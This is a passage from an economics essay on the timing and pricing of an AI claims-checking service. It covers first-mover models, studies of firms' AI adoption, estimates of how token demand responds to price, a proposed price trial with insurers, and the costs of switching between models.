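In the claims example, suppose two operators could each launch at any time, and being first is worth $50,000 more than being second. Neither wants to launch today, because it would lose $145,000 before breaking even. In two and a half months, when a claim costs $0.71, that loss falls to $50,000. One operator launches then, and its losses cancel out the advantage of being first. If being first were worth more than $145,000 extra, both would want to launch today, and an operator could take the loss without gaining the lead. When both launch together before the follower's best date, each earns less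 than either a leader or a follower would.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if being first brings only a small gain, both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date that suits them. Their finding that the two firms earn equal profits does not extend to markets with more than two firms. In *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, Riordan and Salant (1994) studied two firms that compete hard on price and can adopt a series of improvements. They found that the same firm makes every adoption but earns no profit over time. This result may not hold when competition is milder.

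An operator can value pre-emption by estimating how much more it would earn as the first supplier than as the second, then multiplying that by the chance that a rival will launch before break-even. If that chance is 30%, the operator would have to earn at least $483,000 more by being first to justify a loss of $145,000. If no rival is close to launching, the operator can wait until break-even and still be first.

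### How a latecomer can do better

Being second can also be the better position. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) differs from the earlier models in one assumption, that the technology keeps improving after its discovery. One firm may then enter early with a basic product while the other waits, enters with a better one and earns more in the end. Neither firm wants to be first, so no race develops. In the paper's worked example, this happens only if customers differ enough in how much they will pay for quality. If insurers all want the same fixed standard at the lowest price, a better late product has little advantage, and a race is more likely. The paper also assumes that each firm chooses its technology only once, whereas an application that can switch AI models improves along with everyone else's.

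*Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) finds a different advantage in going second. It considers two companies selling models that each handle several tasks at one price per prompt. The latecomer sees the pioneer's price before setting its own. For each task, users pick the model with the lower cost per successful result (price divided by success rate), the same measure Erol and colleagues use. The latecomer can always price low enough to win at least one task, while the pioneer may win none.

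With two tasks, let κ be the latecomer's success rate divided by the pioneer's, and let task 1 be the one where this ratio is higher. If demand falls exponentially as the price rises, at the same rate for both tasks, the pioneer earns nothing at any price when

$$\frac{\kappa_2}{\kappa_1} > \frac{a_1}{a_1 + a_2}$$

where a₁ and a₂ measure the demand for each task. Suppose the pioneer succeeds on 80% of coverage checks and 80% of document checks, and the latecomer on 88% and 80%. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.0, so the left side is 0.91. If coverage checks make up 60% of demand, the latecomer takes everything, because a small price cut wins it the second task as well. If it succeeded on only 40% of document checks, the left side would drop to 0.45. The pioneer could then keep that task by charging little enough that the latecomer preferred a higher price on coverage checks alone.

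Much of this depends on the pioneer being unable to change its price. A real operator can respond to a new competitor within days, which removes most of the advantage of moving second. Mahmood also acknowledges that the model leaves out the data a company collects by releasing early, which could favour the pioneer. The more useful lesson for the claims service is that an early operator needs at least one kind of claim it handles much better than a newcomer could.

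### Whether early adopters of AI perform better

Recent studies of firms and AI mostly cover companies that use AI, with little on companies that sell AI applications below cost. They are more relevant to whether insurers gain by adopting early than to whether the operator gains by launching early.

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for early adoption. Firms that invested more in AI, measured by their employment of workers with AI skills, had faster productivity growth in recent years. According to ITIF, a technology policy think tank, total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) rose by 7.5 percentage points more from 2018 to 2024 at firms where AI workers' share of staff grew faster by one standard deviation. Babina and colleagues trace the gains to durable knowledge that each firm builds up by doing the work, and such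 learning might justify an early start. However, they found no link between AI investment and productivity growth over the previous decade, so the firms that moved earliest may have waited years for a return.

An association like this does not show that AI caused the growth. Firms with good managers or expanding markets may adopt AI sooner and would have grown faster anyway. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, which weakens the simplest version of this objection. But a plant's size and its use of structured management did predict AI use, and either could also help a plant grow.

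Researchers have tried to remove such differences in two ways. One is to compare adopters with similar non-adopters. Duran-Vanegas did this for Colombian manufacturers in *Early AI Adoption and Firm Productivity Growth in a Middle-Income Economy* and found that adopters' labour productivity rose 16% more over 2016–2019. This method can account only for differences that appear in the data, and the data omit much of what makes a company well run.

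The other way is to use variation in adoption that firms do not control. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms. They estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4%. This comes closer to a causal effect, but it compares adopters with non-adopters, and an operator choosing a launch date needs a comparison of early and late adopters.

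The same kind of method gave a far worse short-run result for American manufacturers. In a simple comparison, each standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a 1.33% loss in productivity. When McElheran and colleagues isolated plants whose adoption depended on having AI expertise, the loss was roughly 44%. They caution that this figure applies to firms on the edge of adopting, not to well-prepared ones. The studies also measure AI use differently, and Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, considers such differences a central reason this research reaches different conclusions.

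The later growth of early manufacturers applies only to those that survived the initial losses, so it may overstate the benefit of adopting early. If ten of 100 equal-sized early adopters closed and the other 90 grew by 8%, the group as a whole would shrink by about 3%. The same bias affects stories about start-ups that launched at a loss and later did well.

A randomised trial of 515 fast-growing start-ups, reported in Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), avoids most of these problems. All the start-ups received access to advanced models, credits to use them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The first group found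 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others, with the largest gains among the top tenth of firms. This is strong evidence that knowing where to use AI matters. It does not favour starting early, because the first group raised its revenue by learning from companies that had already reorganised around AI.

### Lessons that expire or spread to rivals

In Spence's model, one firm's learning can spill over to another. The more a rival learns from the operator's experience, the less the operator gains by taking early losses to acquire it. In the trial, start-ups learned valuable lessons from case studies alone. One built a system for classification, compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks. A competitor could plausibly build a basic claims checker just as fast, though it would still have to win the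 insurers' trust.

Model suppliers have also lost their leads quickly. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled over half of the tokens processed by open-weight models on OpenRouter, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. A year later, no open-weight model handled more than a quarter.

Newer models can make the pioneer's engineering worthless even if nobody copies it. Before late 2024, developers used elaborate instructions, outside tools and training in self-criticism to try to get models to reason. Then OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems step by step on its own, and much of that work became unnecessary. In the claims service, the same could happen to code that splits long files into pieces, or to instructions that correct one model's quirks. A collection of difficult claims with agreed answers would remain useful, because each new model needs testing on them. An insurer's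 permission to keep those claims would also remain useful, and a rival cannot copy that permission.

An operator can allow for this by assuming that its advantage fades. An advantage of five cents a claim that halves every six months is worth about $36,000 in total, compared with $50,000 a year if it lasted. To recover $145,000 at that rate of decay, the operator would need an initial advantage of 20 cents a claim, half of what insurers pay.

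## Testing whether demand grows when prices fall

The calculations so far have assumed that the claims service handles a million claims a year at full volume, however far AI prices fall. Many people in the industry expect lower prices to increase use substantially, and an operator who agrees may accept a larger early loss to build a larger business later. The price elasticity of demand measures this growth as the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy for each 1% fall in price.

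### What a halved price does to volume and spending

Let ε be the elasticity, and suppose it is the same at every price. If the price falls to a fraction k of its old level, volume changes by a factor of $k^{-\varepsilon}$. Spending is price times volume, so it changes by a factor of $k^{1-\varepsilon}$. Halving the price has these effects:

| Elasticity | Volume | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | falls 29% |
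| 1 | 2 times as much | stays level |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | rises 41% |

The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. People in the AI industry now cite the Jevons effect when token prices drop, often meaning only that token use rises, which happens at any price elasticity of demand above zero. Suppliers need demand to respond more strongly than that. Demirer and colleagues work out how strongly for a market where competition keeps the price equal to the cost of supply. Spending then equals the cost of the resources used, so cheaper supply increases spending only if the elasticity is above one. If better software doubles the tokens a GPU can produce and the price halves, customers have to more than double their use before suppliers need another GPU.

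A price cut needs a higher elasticity to raise profit than to raise revenue, because each additional claim adds costs. Suppose the service spends $0.10 to check each claim and the operator halves its price from $0.40 to $0.20. Profit per claim drops from $0.30 to $0.10, so volume has to triple to keep total profit level, which takes an elasticity of about 1.6. At an elasticity of 1.5, revenue rises by 41% but profit falls from $300,000 to $283,000 a year.

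### Demand for tokens and demand for the finished service

Cheaper tokens lower the operator's costs, but insurers are buying checked claims. If the service still charges $0.40 for each one, insurers have no new reason to send more.

Even an operator that passes on the whole saving may see little growth, because tokens are only part of what customers pay for. Suppose a service charges $1.00 a task and spends $0.40 of it on tokens. If the token price halves, the service can charge $0.80. If demand for the service has a price elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 40% more tasks, so the operator buys 40% more tokens at half the price. The elasticity of its demand for tokens is therefore only about 0.5.

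Token use can also grow without customers buying more tasks, if newer models use more tokens per task. A fourfold rise in tokens could mean that customers checked four times as many claims, or that they checked the same number with four times as much text per claim.

Total demand for tokens could respond strongly to price without any gain for a claims-checking service, because the growth may come from new uses. An insurer does not receive more claims when checking them becomes cheaper. If it already sends half its claims to the service, the number it sends can at most double, at any price. Further growth has to come from jobs that nobody thought worth paying for before, such as rechecking claims the insurer settled years ago, and other companies may build the products for those jobs.

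### Price differences between hosts of the same model

The most careful estimate of how token use responds to price comes from the December 2025 working paper by Demirer and colleagues. They estimated this elasticity using only OpenRouter data, collecting daily prices and token counts from its public pages. They also had daily records of individual firms' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025, which they used to study how many models each firm used and how firms reacted to new ones.

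Comparing prices and use across models would give a misleading answer, because better models cost more and also attract more customers. Demirer and colleagues got around this with open-weight models, which many hosts sell at different and often changing prices. Late in 2025, at least ten hosts were selling each of 14 such models. (Suppliers of closed models rarely change a model's price, which leaves little to measure.) For host i, model m and day t, they estimated

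$$\ln Q_{imt} = \beta_1 \ln P_{imt} + \beta_2 \ln S_{imt} + \beta_3 \ln L_{imt} + \beta_4 \ln X_{imt} + \gamma_{tm} + \delta_{im} + u_{imt}$$

where Q is the number of tokens, P the input price, S the speed of output, L the delay before the first token and X the longest text the host accepts. The term γ absorbs anything that affects every host of a model on the same day, such as a rival's release. The term δ absorbs lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation. The elasticity is −β₁, and what identifies it is a host changing its price while others do not, or a host entering or leaving.

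With 32,539 observations, controlling only for the date gave an estimate of 0.55, and comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08. The full equation gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be above or below one.

Some of that response comes from OpenRouter's routing software rather than from customers' decisions. Users can let the software choose a host, and it takes price into account, so a price cut can attract traffic automatically. Speed is a separate problem because heavy traffic slows a host down, but leaving out the performance measures hardly changed the result.

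The larger problem is that the estimate includes customers who only switch hosts. Suppose two hosts of a model each process 100 million tokens a day, and one cuts its price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.11, its volume rises to about 112 million. If 9 million of the extra 12 million tokens came from the other host, total use grew only 1.5%, from 200 million to 203 million. The average price fell about 5%, so the elasticity for the model as a whole is roughly 0.3.

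Demirer and colleagues read their result as evidence against a short-run Jevons effect, and the evidence may be stronger than they claim. Hosts of the same model sell nearly the same product, so customers should switch to the one with the lowest price, and the host-level elasticity should be far above one. Because it is only 1.11, probably either few customers shop around or demand for the model itself hardly responds to price from day to day.

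The equation cannot detect growth in demand that takes longer to appear. If every host halved its price and a thousand companies built new products in response, use would rise at every host at once, and γ would absorb the increase. Demirer and colleagues leave this possibility open. Firms may take a long time to decide whether and how to use AI, so a price fall that barely changes use within days could raise it considerably over a year.

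Their study of new releases gives a hint of such growth. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but well short of the best models. It took no obvious share from other popular models, and total use grew along with its own, as one would expect if its price made new jobs worthwhile. A large new customer arriving on OpenRouter that month would have produced the same pattern.

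### Customers who buy better models instead of more tokens

The 2026 version of the paper, which Demirer and colleagues published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses data from OpenRouter but not Azure, and its abstract no longer lists an elasticity among the findings. In a passage reprinted in the German-language newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the economists observe that firms upgrade to more capable models as prices fall. The median token's capability score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price users paid stayed roughly level, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

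Ethan Ding's warning that users come to expect more could therefore also apply to the claims service, if insurers hear that AI prices are falling and ask for fewer errors rather than more checks. The operator would then spend the saving on a stronger model without selling any more checks.

OpenRouter's usage study, by Aubakirova and colleagues, also suggests that price is only one consideration. Open-weight models levelled off at around 30% of tokens in late 2025, although Demirer and colleagues estimate that they cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Use of open-weight models jumped when strong new ones such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 appeared, and it stayed high afterwards. Those releases changed quality and price together, so the jumps don't show how demand responds to price alone.

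These users are probably more alert to price than an insurer would be. According to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), businesses use platforms such as OpenRouter to compare prices and move simpler tasks to cheaper models. Many of OpenRouter's customers are young companies building apps, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use.

### Falling prices and flat spending at Ramp's customers

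Ramp's records cover a broader group of companies: more than 85,000 American businesses, tracked through its corporate cards and bill payments. The effective price in its data reflects these businesses' mix of input and output tokens and any caching discounts.

By September 2026, that price had fallen 41% from its March peak and spending had stopped growing. In October, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token spending had been flat for two months while token use kept rising. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that this had never happened before in Ramp's data. Spending growth was still slow a month later. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that AI spending rose 1.65% in October and that the average token price fell 21% over the latest month.

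If both figures describe the same purchases, token use rose by about 29% in a month (1.0165/0.79). A 21% price fall with nearly level spending looks like an elasticity of about one, or 1.07 to be exact. But that calculation credits the whole rise in use to the lower price. Let a be the growth in log volume that would have happened at an unchanged price. Then

$$\Delta \ln Q = a - \varepsilon\,\Delta \ln P$$

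The two observed changes cannot determine both a and ε, so the elasticity depends on what one assumes about a.

| Change in use that month at an unchanged price | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| Fall of 5% | 1.29 |
| No change | 1.07 |
| Rise of 10% | 0.67 |
| Rise of 20% | 0.30 |
| Rise of 29% | 0 |

Use has been growing fast for reasons besides price, as models improve and more firms try them. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) reports that token volume in Ramp's data grew 85-fold from January 2025 to mid-November 2026, or about 22% a month on average. Falling prices caused some of that growth, so the 22% can't simply be used as the value of *a*. Still, the lower rows of the table are more plausible than the upper ones.

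The average price also depends partly on which models customers choose. If a firm moves half its tokens from a model that costs $1.00 per million to one that costs $0.20, its average price drops by 40% even though no supplier has cut its prices. Kharazian reported in September, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, that companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Switching to cheaper models in this way lowers the average price and holds down spending.

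Caching can make the elasticity appear to be near one even when prices haven't changed and no extra work is being done. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that longer agent sessions lower the average price because so much of their text comes from the cache. Suppose a firm buys a million tokens for $1.00, and its agents then also re-read a million cached tokens for $0.10. Its volume doubles, its spending rises by 10% and its average price falls by 45%. The elasticity calculated from those totals would be about 1.2.

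Tunguz is much more optimistic. He reports that volume in Ramp's data grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold, and that each 1% price cut brings 4.3% more tokens. Attributing all of that growth in volume to a 43% price drop gives 4.3. However, his volume and spending figures imply that the price fell by 58%, which would reduce the elasticity to 2.8. For OpenRouter, where he reports 50-fold growth in volume and 21-fold growth in spending, the same correction reduces his estimate from 6.8 to about 4.5. Neither corrected figure allows for other causes of growth, so neither is safe to use in a forecast.

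Tunguz's other evidence deserves more weight. Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost of a task in November 2025. A new model also brings better results, so the lower price can't explain the whole increase, but customers clearly did not respond by spending less. Tunguz adds that corporate card data misses direct contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Spending outside Ramp's data evidently kept growing, which may be why Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, a period that includes both of the flat months at Ramp.

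Total spending also depends heavily on a small number of companies. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. At that share, a 10% change in their spending affects the total as much as a 40% change in everyone else's. They are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so their spending tends to rise and fall together. They cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, according to Roytburg.

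The median firm in this top group spent $10,200 per employee in October, against $16.32 for the median firm overall. Even the lower figure is probably above the median for the wider economy, because SemiAnalysis describes Ramp's customers as unusually keen on technology and puts the median Fortune 500 company well below $100 per employee a year. An insurer buying claims checks probably resembles those large companies more than the start-ups that drive Ramp's totals.

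### Slow growth or a lasting limit

Flat spending could mean that the Jevons effect is real but slow, because most companies have barely started using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of the business. Of those, 57% used it in three or fewer. The journal version of Demirer and colleagues' paper, in an extract quoted in *KI ist anders*, describes the products that put models to practical use as still in their infancy outside a few industries. If so, the demand that cheap tokens make possible won't appear until those products are built.

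In Ramp's data, customer support's share of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department also rose, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, though engineering still had 72%. Kharazian notes that support work suits fast, cheap models, and he is unsure it can add much to suppliers' revenue. The rise matters more to an operator than that revenue does, because it shows companies adopting a new kind of work within months. Some growth in spending has a different cause. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) expects image and video generation to push spending up because it costs more than text.

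The alternative explanation is that price no longer holds most customers back. Kharazian finds slow growth at typical firms even though their tokens keep getting cheaper. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms use AI. That share is far higher than in the Census survey, which samples a different set of firms. But the executives used AI for only limited periods, and their firms reported little effect on employment or productivity over three years, though they expected sizeable effects in future.

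Staff time is one such limit. Suppose an examiner at an insurer earns $50 an hour and needs six minutes to read a finding from the claims service and act on it. Each check then costs the insurer $5.40, of which the service receives $0.40. Halving the service's price lowers the insurer's full cost by less than 4%. Even if the insurer's demand had an elasticity of 1.5 with respect to that full cost, it would send only about 6% more claims. Halving the examiner's time to three minutes would lower the full cost to $2.90, and at the same elasticity the insurer would send about two and a half times as many claims as before. The service's operator would therefore gain far more from findings that examiners can trust quickly than from cheaper tokens.

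Companies use less AI on Sundays, which is some evidence that staff time matters. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) examines how token use is spread over the week. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would have about a seventh of token use, or 14%. Its share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. If so, the number of working hours limits how fast use can grow.

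The conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. One reader of the newsletter version, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026), objected that work arrives on weekdays. An agent that closed every support ticket without human help would still be busiest from Monday to Friday, because that is when customers write. The falling Sunday share is harder to explain this way, unless companies have been adding work that arrives only on weekdays. Another reader described how trust limits autonomy at AT&T, which has nearly 500 agent workflows in production. All of them began under human supervision, and AT&T gives a workflow more freedom only when its accuracy passes the mid-to-high 90s in percent.

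Each explanation probably holds for some customers, and a limit on attention or trust can ease as models improve. The launch decision depends more on when demand would grow than on which explanation is right. At the fivefold rate, the claims service is expected to break even in 6.8 months. Insurers may need longer than that to connect systems and change how examiners work, so the operator should not count on price-driven growth before the service breaks even.

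### A price trial for one application

To find out how many claims insurers would send at $0.40, the operator can offer that price now to a small random group of customers and charge the others enough to cover today's cost. No study of the token market can provide this number.

Suppose five insurers with 20 claims offices each agree to take part, and each office pays for checks from its own budget. The operator draws four offices at random from each insurer and charges them $0.40 a claim. The other 80 offices pay $1.00. If the cheap offices send R times as many claims each as the others, the elasticity over this range is

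$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln R}{\ln(1.00/0.40)} \approx \frac{\ln R}{0.92}$$

An R of 1.6 means an elasticity of about 0.5, and an R of 2.5 means an elasticity of one. If R is only 1.6, a service that would attract a million claims a year at $0.40 would attract 625,000 at $1.00. It could charge $1.00, break even from the first claim and make a profit as soon as its costs fell. Selling at $0.40 makes sense only if the low price brings in a large part of the volume. Many companies that plan to launch at a loss assume it will, without checking.

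Twenty offices at the lower price are enough for a useful answer. If claim volumes at otherwise similar offices differ by around 40%, the trial would measure the elasticity to within about 0.2, which is precise enough to distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from 1. With five offices at the lower price and 20 others, the margin of error would be over 0.4, which is too wide to distinguish them.

The discount has to last, so the operator could promise the price for a year. Customers who expect it to end soon may rush old claims through while checks are cheap, which would exaggerate demand, or decide that reorganising their work for a few months isn't worth the trouble, which would understate it. At 200 claims a month from each discounted office, the trial would lose about $7,000 before breaking even if costs fell at the fivefold rate, or $29,000 over the year if they never fell. The operator should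 calculate R every month. If R keeps rising, demand is growing slowly as customers adapt. If it settles near one within a few months, something other than price is holding customers back.

To find out what limits demand besides price, the operator can give 20 of the full-price offices help connecting their systems and a shorter report for examiners. If those offices send more claims than the discounted offices, the money set aside for early losses would be better spent on integration.

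Insurers could send claims through whichever office pays less, which would make the comparison overstate demand, just as customers switching hosts does on OpenRouter. The operator can prevent this by accepting only each office's own claims. If head office pays the bill, local staff have no reason to respond to the price, so the operator has to vary the price between insurers instead.

The trial with offices measures only how much existing customers use, so the operator would need a separate test to learn whether a low price wins new ones. It can quote $1.00 or $0.40 at random to insurers that have not yet signed. With so few insurers, the results will be rough. If two out of ten signed at $1.00 and five out of ten at $0.40, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. It would also help to ask the insurers that refused $0.40 why they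 did, because if price was not the reason, a later fall in token prices is unlikely to change their minds.

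## Moving a running application to cheaper models

The claims service will break even only if its inference cost falls, and most of the fall in AI prices comes from new models. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models, which customers can get only from the creator or its partners, keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. In an average week, weighted by use, 0.9% of closed-model prices changed, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. At the closed-model rate, a price has only about a 37% chance of changing within a year, and some changes are increases. Zhu's matched-model index, which fell only 7% a year, is consistent with existing models rarely getting cheaper.

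OpenAI broke the pattern when it cut its GPT-5.6 prices in the summer of 2026. But customers on the Sol model still did better by moving to the version released in September, which cost half the August promotional price per token.

An operator that uses an open-weight model can also move to a cheaper host while keeping the same model and usually the same prompts. It should test the new host first, because some hosts cut costs by running a model at lower numerical precision or accepting only shorter texts.

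### What ties an application to its model

Prompts tuned for one model may work less well on another. Tursio, which sells software that turns plain-English questions into database queries, built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed every test on that model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. A 2% failure rate would affect 20,000 of the million claims that the service handles in a year. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it left out steps that the old model had inferred. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that Tursio's software could not read. After Tursio rewrote the prompts, they passed every test on GPT-4.1.

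Verint, which makes software for call centres, had less trouble with its prompt than Tursio did. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The old prompt worked well on most of the new models, and three ways of rewriting it brought no clear improvement. Output format was a bigger obstacle. Two candidates could not reliably produce the structured text that Verint's software expects, and a third did so only after Verint added examples to the prompt. Tursio may have had more to rewrite because it makes 33 model calls for an average question, while Verint's service is built around one prompt.

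The software around the model may need to change too, because a design that an operator can afford on its current model may be too expensive on the next. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that analyse data and found that splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 for one group of models and by 4.0 for another.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on an operator's own examples, ties an application more closely to its model. The operator can keep the examples but has to repeat the training on the new model. A related technique uses training to produce strings of numbers that replace a written prompt. These stop working when the model changes, because the new model represents text differently, so *Don't Start Over* (2026) trains a converter to carry them over. Stored documents and conversation histories are easier to move because they are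 ordinary text. The operator has to rebuild its cache, but processing a 20,000-token claim file again at $2 per million tokens costs only four cents.

Getting a new model approved may take longer than the engineering. Verint considered only models that had passed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing and running costs and were available in every region where its customers needed them. These requirements ruled out many models. The claims service might need approval from each of its 20 insurers before using a new model on their customers' letters.

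A volume contract can cancel the whole saving. If the operator has promised to spend $300,000 with a supplier this year and leaves after spending half, it still owes the other $150,000. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, has urged AI companies to charge businesses now the lower prices they expect in future (葉, 2026, *AI運算成本暴增 企業加速轉用平價模型尋求解方*). An operator that signs a volume contract could at least ask for the right to spend the promised money on newer models at their list prices.

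The cost of disrupting staff habits is harder to estimate. Examiners who have used the service for a year know where its findings tend to be wrong, and they check those places first. A new model with the same error rate can cause more trouble for a while if it makes its mistakes in different places.

### What suppliers can charge a customer who is tied

Economists call all these obstacles switching costs. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) use a simple model to explain how switching costs affect prices. Two identical suppliers compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs a supplier $c_1$ in the first period and $c_2$ in the second. Changing supplier costs the customer $s$, and neither supplier can commit to a future price.

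In the second period the rival offers $c_2$, so the current supplier can charge almost $c_2 + s$ without losing the customer. Both suppliers foresee this extra profit and compete for it in the first period, which pushes the first price down to $c_1 - s$. The customer pays

$$p_1 + p_2 = (c_1 - s) + (c_2 + s) = c_1 + c_2$$

so the early bargain exactly offsets the later overcharge.

In a longer version, new customers arrive every period. Each customer stays in the market for another period with probability ρ, and suppliers value a dollar next period at δ dollars today. A supplier then charges a new customer $c - \rho\delta s$ and an existing one $c + (1-\rho\delta)s$. If moving costs $30,000 (s), each period is a year and ρδ is 0.8, a new customer pays $24,000 less than c in the first year and $6,000 more than c in each later year.

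In these models, the switching cost limits how much a supplier can overcharge. An operator that can move for $30,000 therefore risks little, while one that would have to spend $300,000 could lose ten times as much. Early discounts may not make up for the higher prices later. Farrell and Klemperer give the example of suppliers that spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts. They add that suppliers can also exploit locked-in customers through poor quality.

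AI suppliers publish one price list for everyone, so they cannot openly charge existing customers more for the same model. They can get a similar result by leaving an old model at its old price and selling a better one for less. Customers who cannot switch to the new model then pay more than new customers do, even if the supplier did not intend this.

Introductory offers are common. 锦缎's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the customer-support company Pylon received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one AI supplier in 2026 and smaller amounts from two others. An operator should count free tokens at their normal price when calculating its cost per completed task, because they run out.

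### How often customers switch

Leading models lose their position quickly. The ten models used most on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten handled about 30% in September, and none of them had been released by February. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of new models jumped on release and levelled off within weeks.

This turnover overstates how much customers switch, because the market was growing fast. In Fradkin's data, OpenRouter's daily volume rose from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. Even if every January customer had kept using the same model at the same volume, those models' combined share would have dropped from 100% to about 20%.

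Records of individual firms show much less movement between models. In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms did over 90% of their usage on one model, a pattern Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. A firm could still replace its main model every few months while concentrating its use on one model at a time. Azure also sold mostly OpenAI models in that period, so customers who wanted to compare suppliers may have done so elsewhere.

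Customers who switch models often stay with the same supplier, as Claude users did when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at $3 per million input tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, compared with 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, a better fit with coding tools, or strengths that benchmarks missed. He also found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code each used a mix of models. But users of these apps can choose their own models, so the mix is weak evidence of what a company would do when picking one model for one job.

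Surveys from 2026 disagree about how hard switching is. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 71% of the 1,000 executives in an IBM study said it would be difficult to change their main AI supplier or model. Andreessen Horowitz found that many large companies still use older OpenAI models because they "work well enough". By contrast, Dataiku reports that 81% of 600 chief information officers expected to rely on at least two suppliers in 2026, and Pylon's chief executive says customers now have no loyalty. IBM and Dataiku both sell products for managing several models, so they gain if companies worry about depending on one. Young software companies probably switch easily, while a company that supplies an insurer is more like the large firms in the IBM study.

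### Why cheaper open-weight models go unused

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much customers could save by switching from closed to open-weight models. On OpenRouter, closed models handled about 80% of tokens, although they cost on average six times as much as open-weight models. For each closed model in each week of summer 2025, the researchers looked for an open-weight model that was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark. For example, GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens, while Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored higher on tests of science and coding. Moving all such use to the better open-weight model would have cut average prices by about 70%. Applied to the whole market, that reduction would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

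The total is very uncertain, because OpenRouter handles around 1% of the market or less. The calculation also treats a token as the same amount of work on every model. Nous Research found that open-weight models use 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. At a sixth of the price per token, the extra tokens reduce the saving from 83% to between 33% and 75%. Some of the saving doesn't require an open-weight model, since Nagle and Yue note that newer closed models were often cheaper and better too.

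They list other possible reasons for staying with a closed model, including switching costs, security worries, wanting an established supplier to hold responsible, and not knowing about the alternatives. They cannot tell from their data how much each reason matters. Many customers may stay just because their bills are too small to justify moving. If a move costs $30,000 and cuts token spending by 70%, a company has to be spending about $43,000 a year on tokens to recover the cost within a year.

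Customers have since moved in large numbers. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 34% in January 2026 to 65% in June, according to Citi figures reported by 葉. An obstacle that shrank this much in five months was probably not permanent, though switching is far easier on OpenRouter than at most companies. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that rising bills had made companies more careful about AI spending by the summer.

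### When a move pays for itself

Suppose the claims service has reached a cost of $0.40 per completed claim, and a new model would do the same work for $0.30. The move costs $30,000, mostly in staff time. If M is the cost of the move, q the number of tasks a year and d the saving on each, the payback time in years is

$$\frac{M}{q \times d} = \frac{30{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10} = 0.3$$

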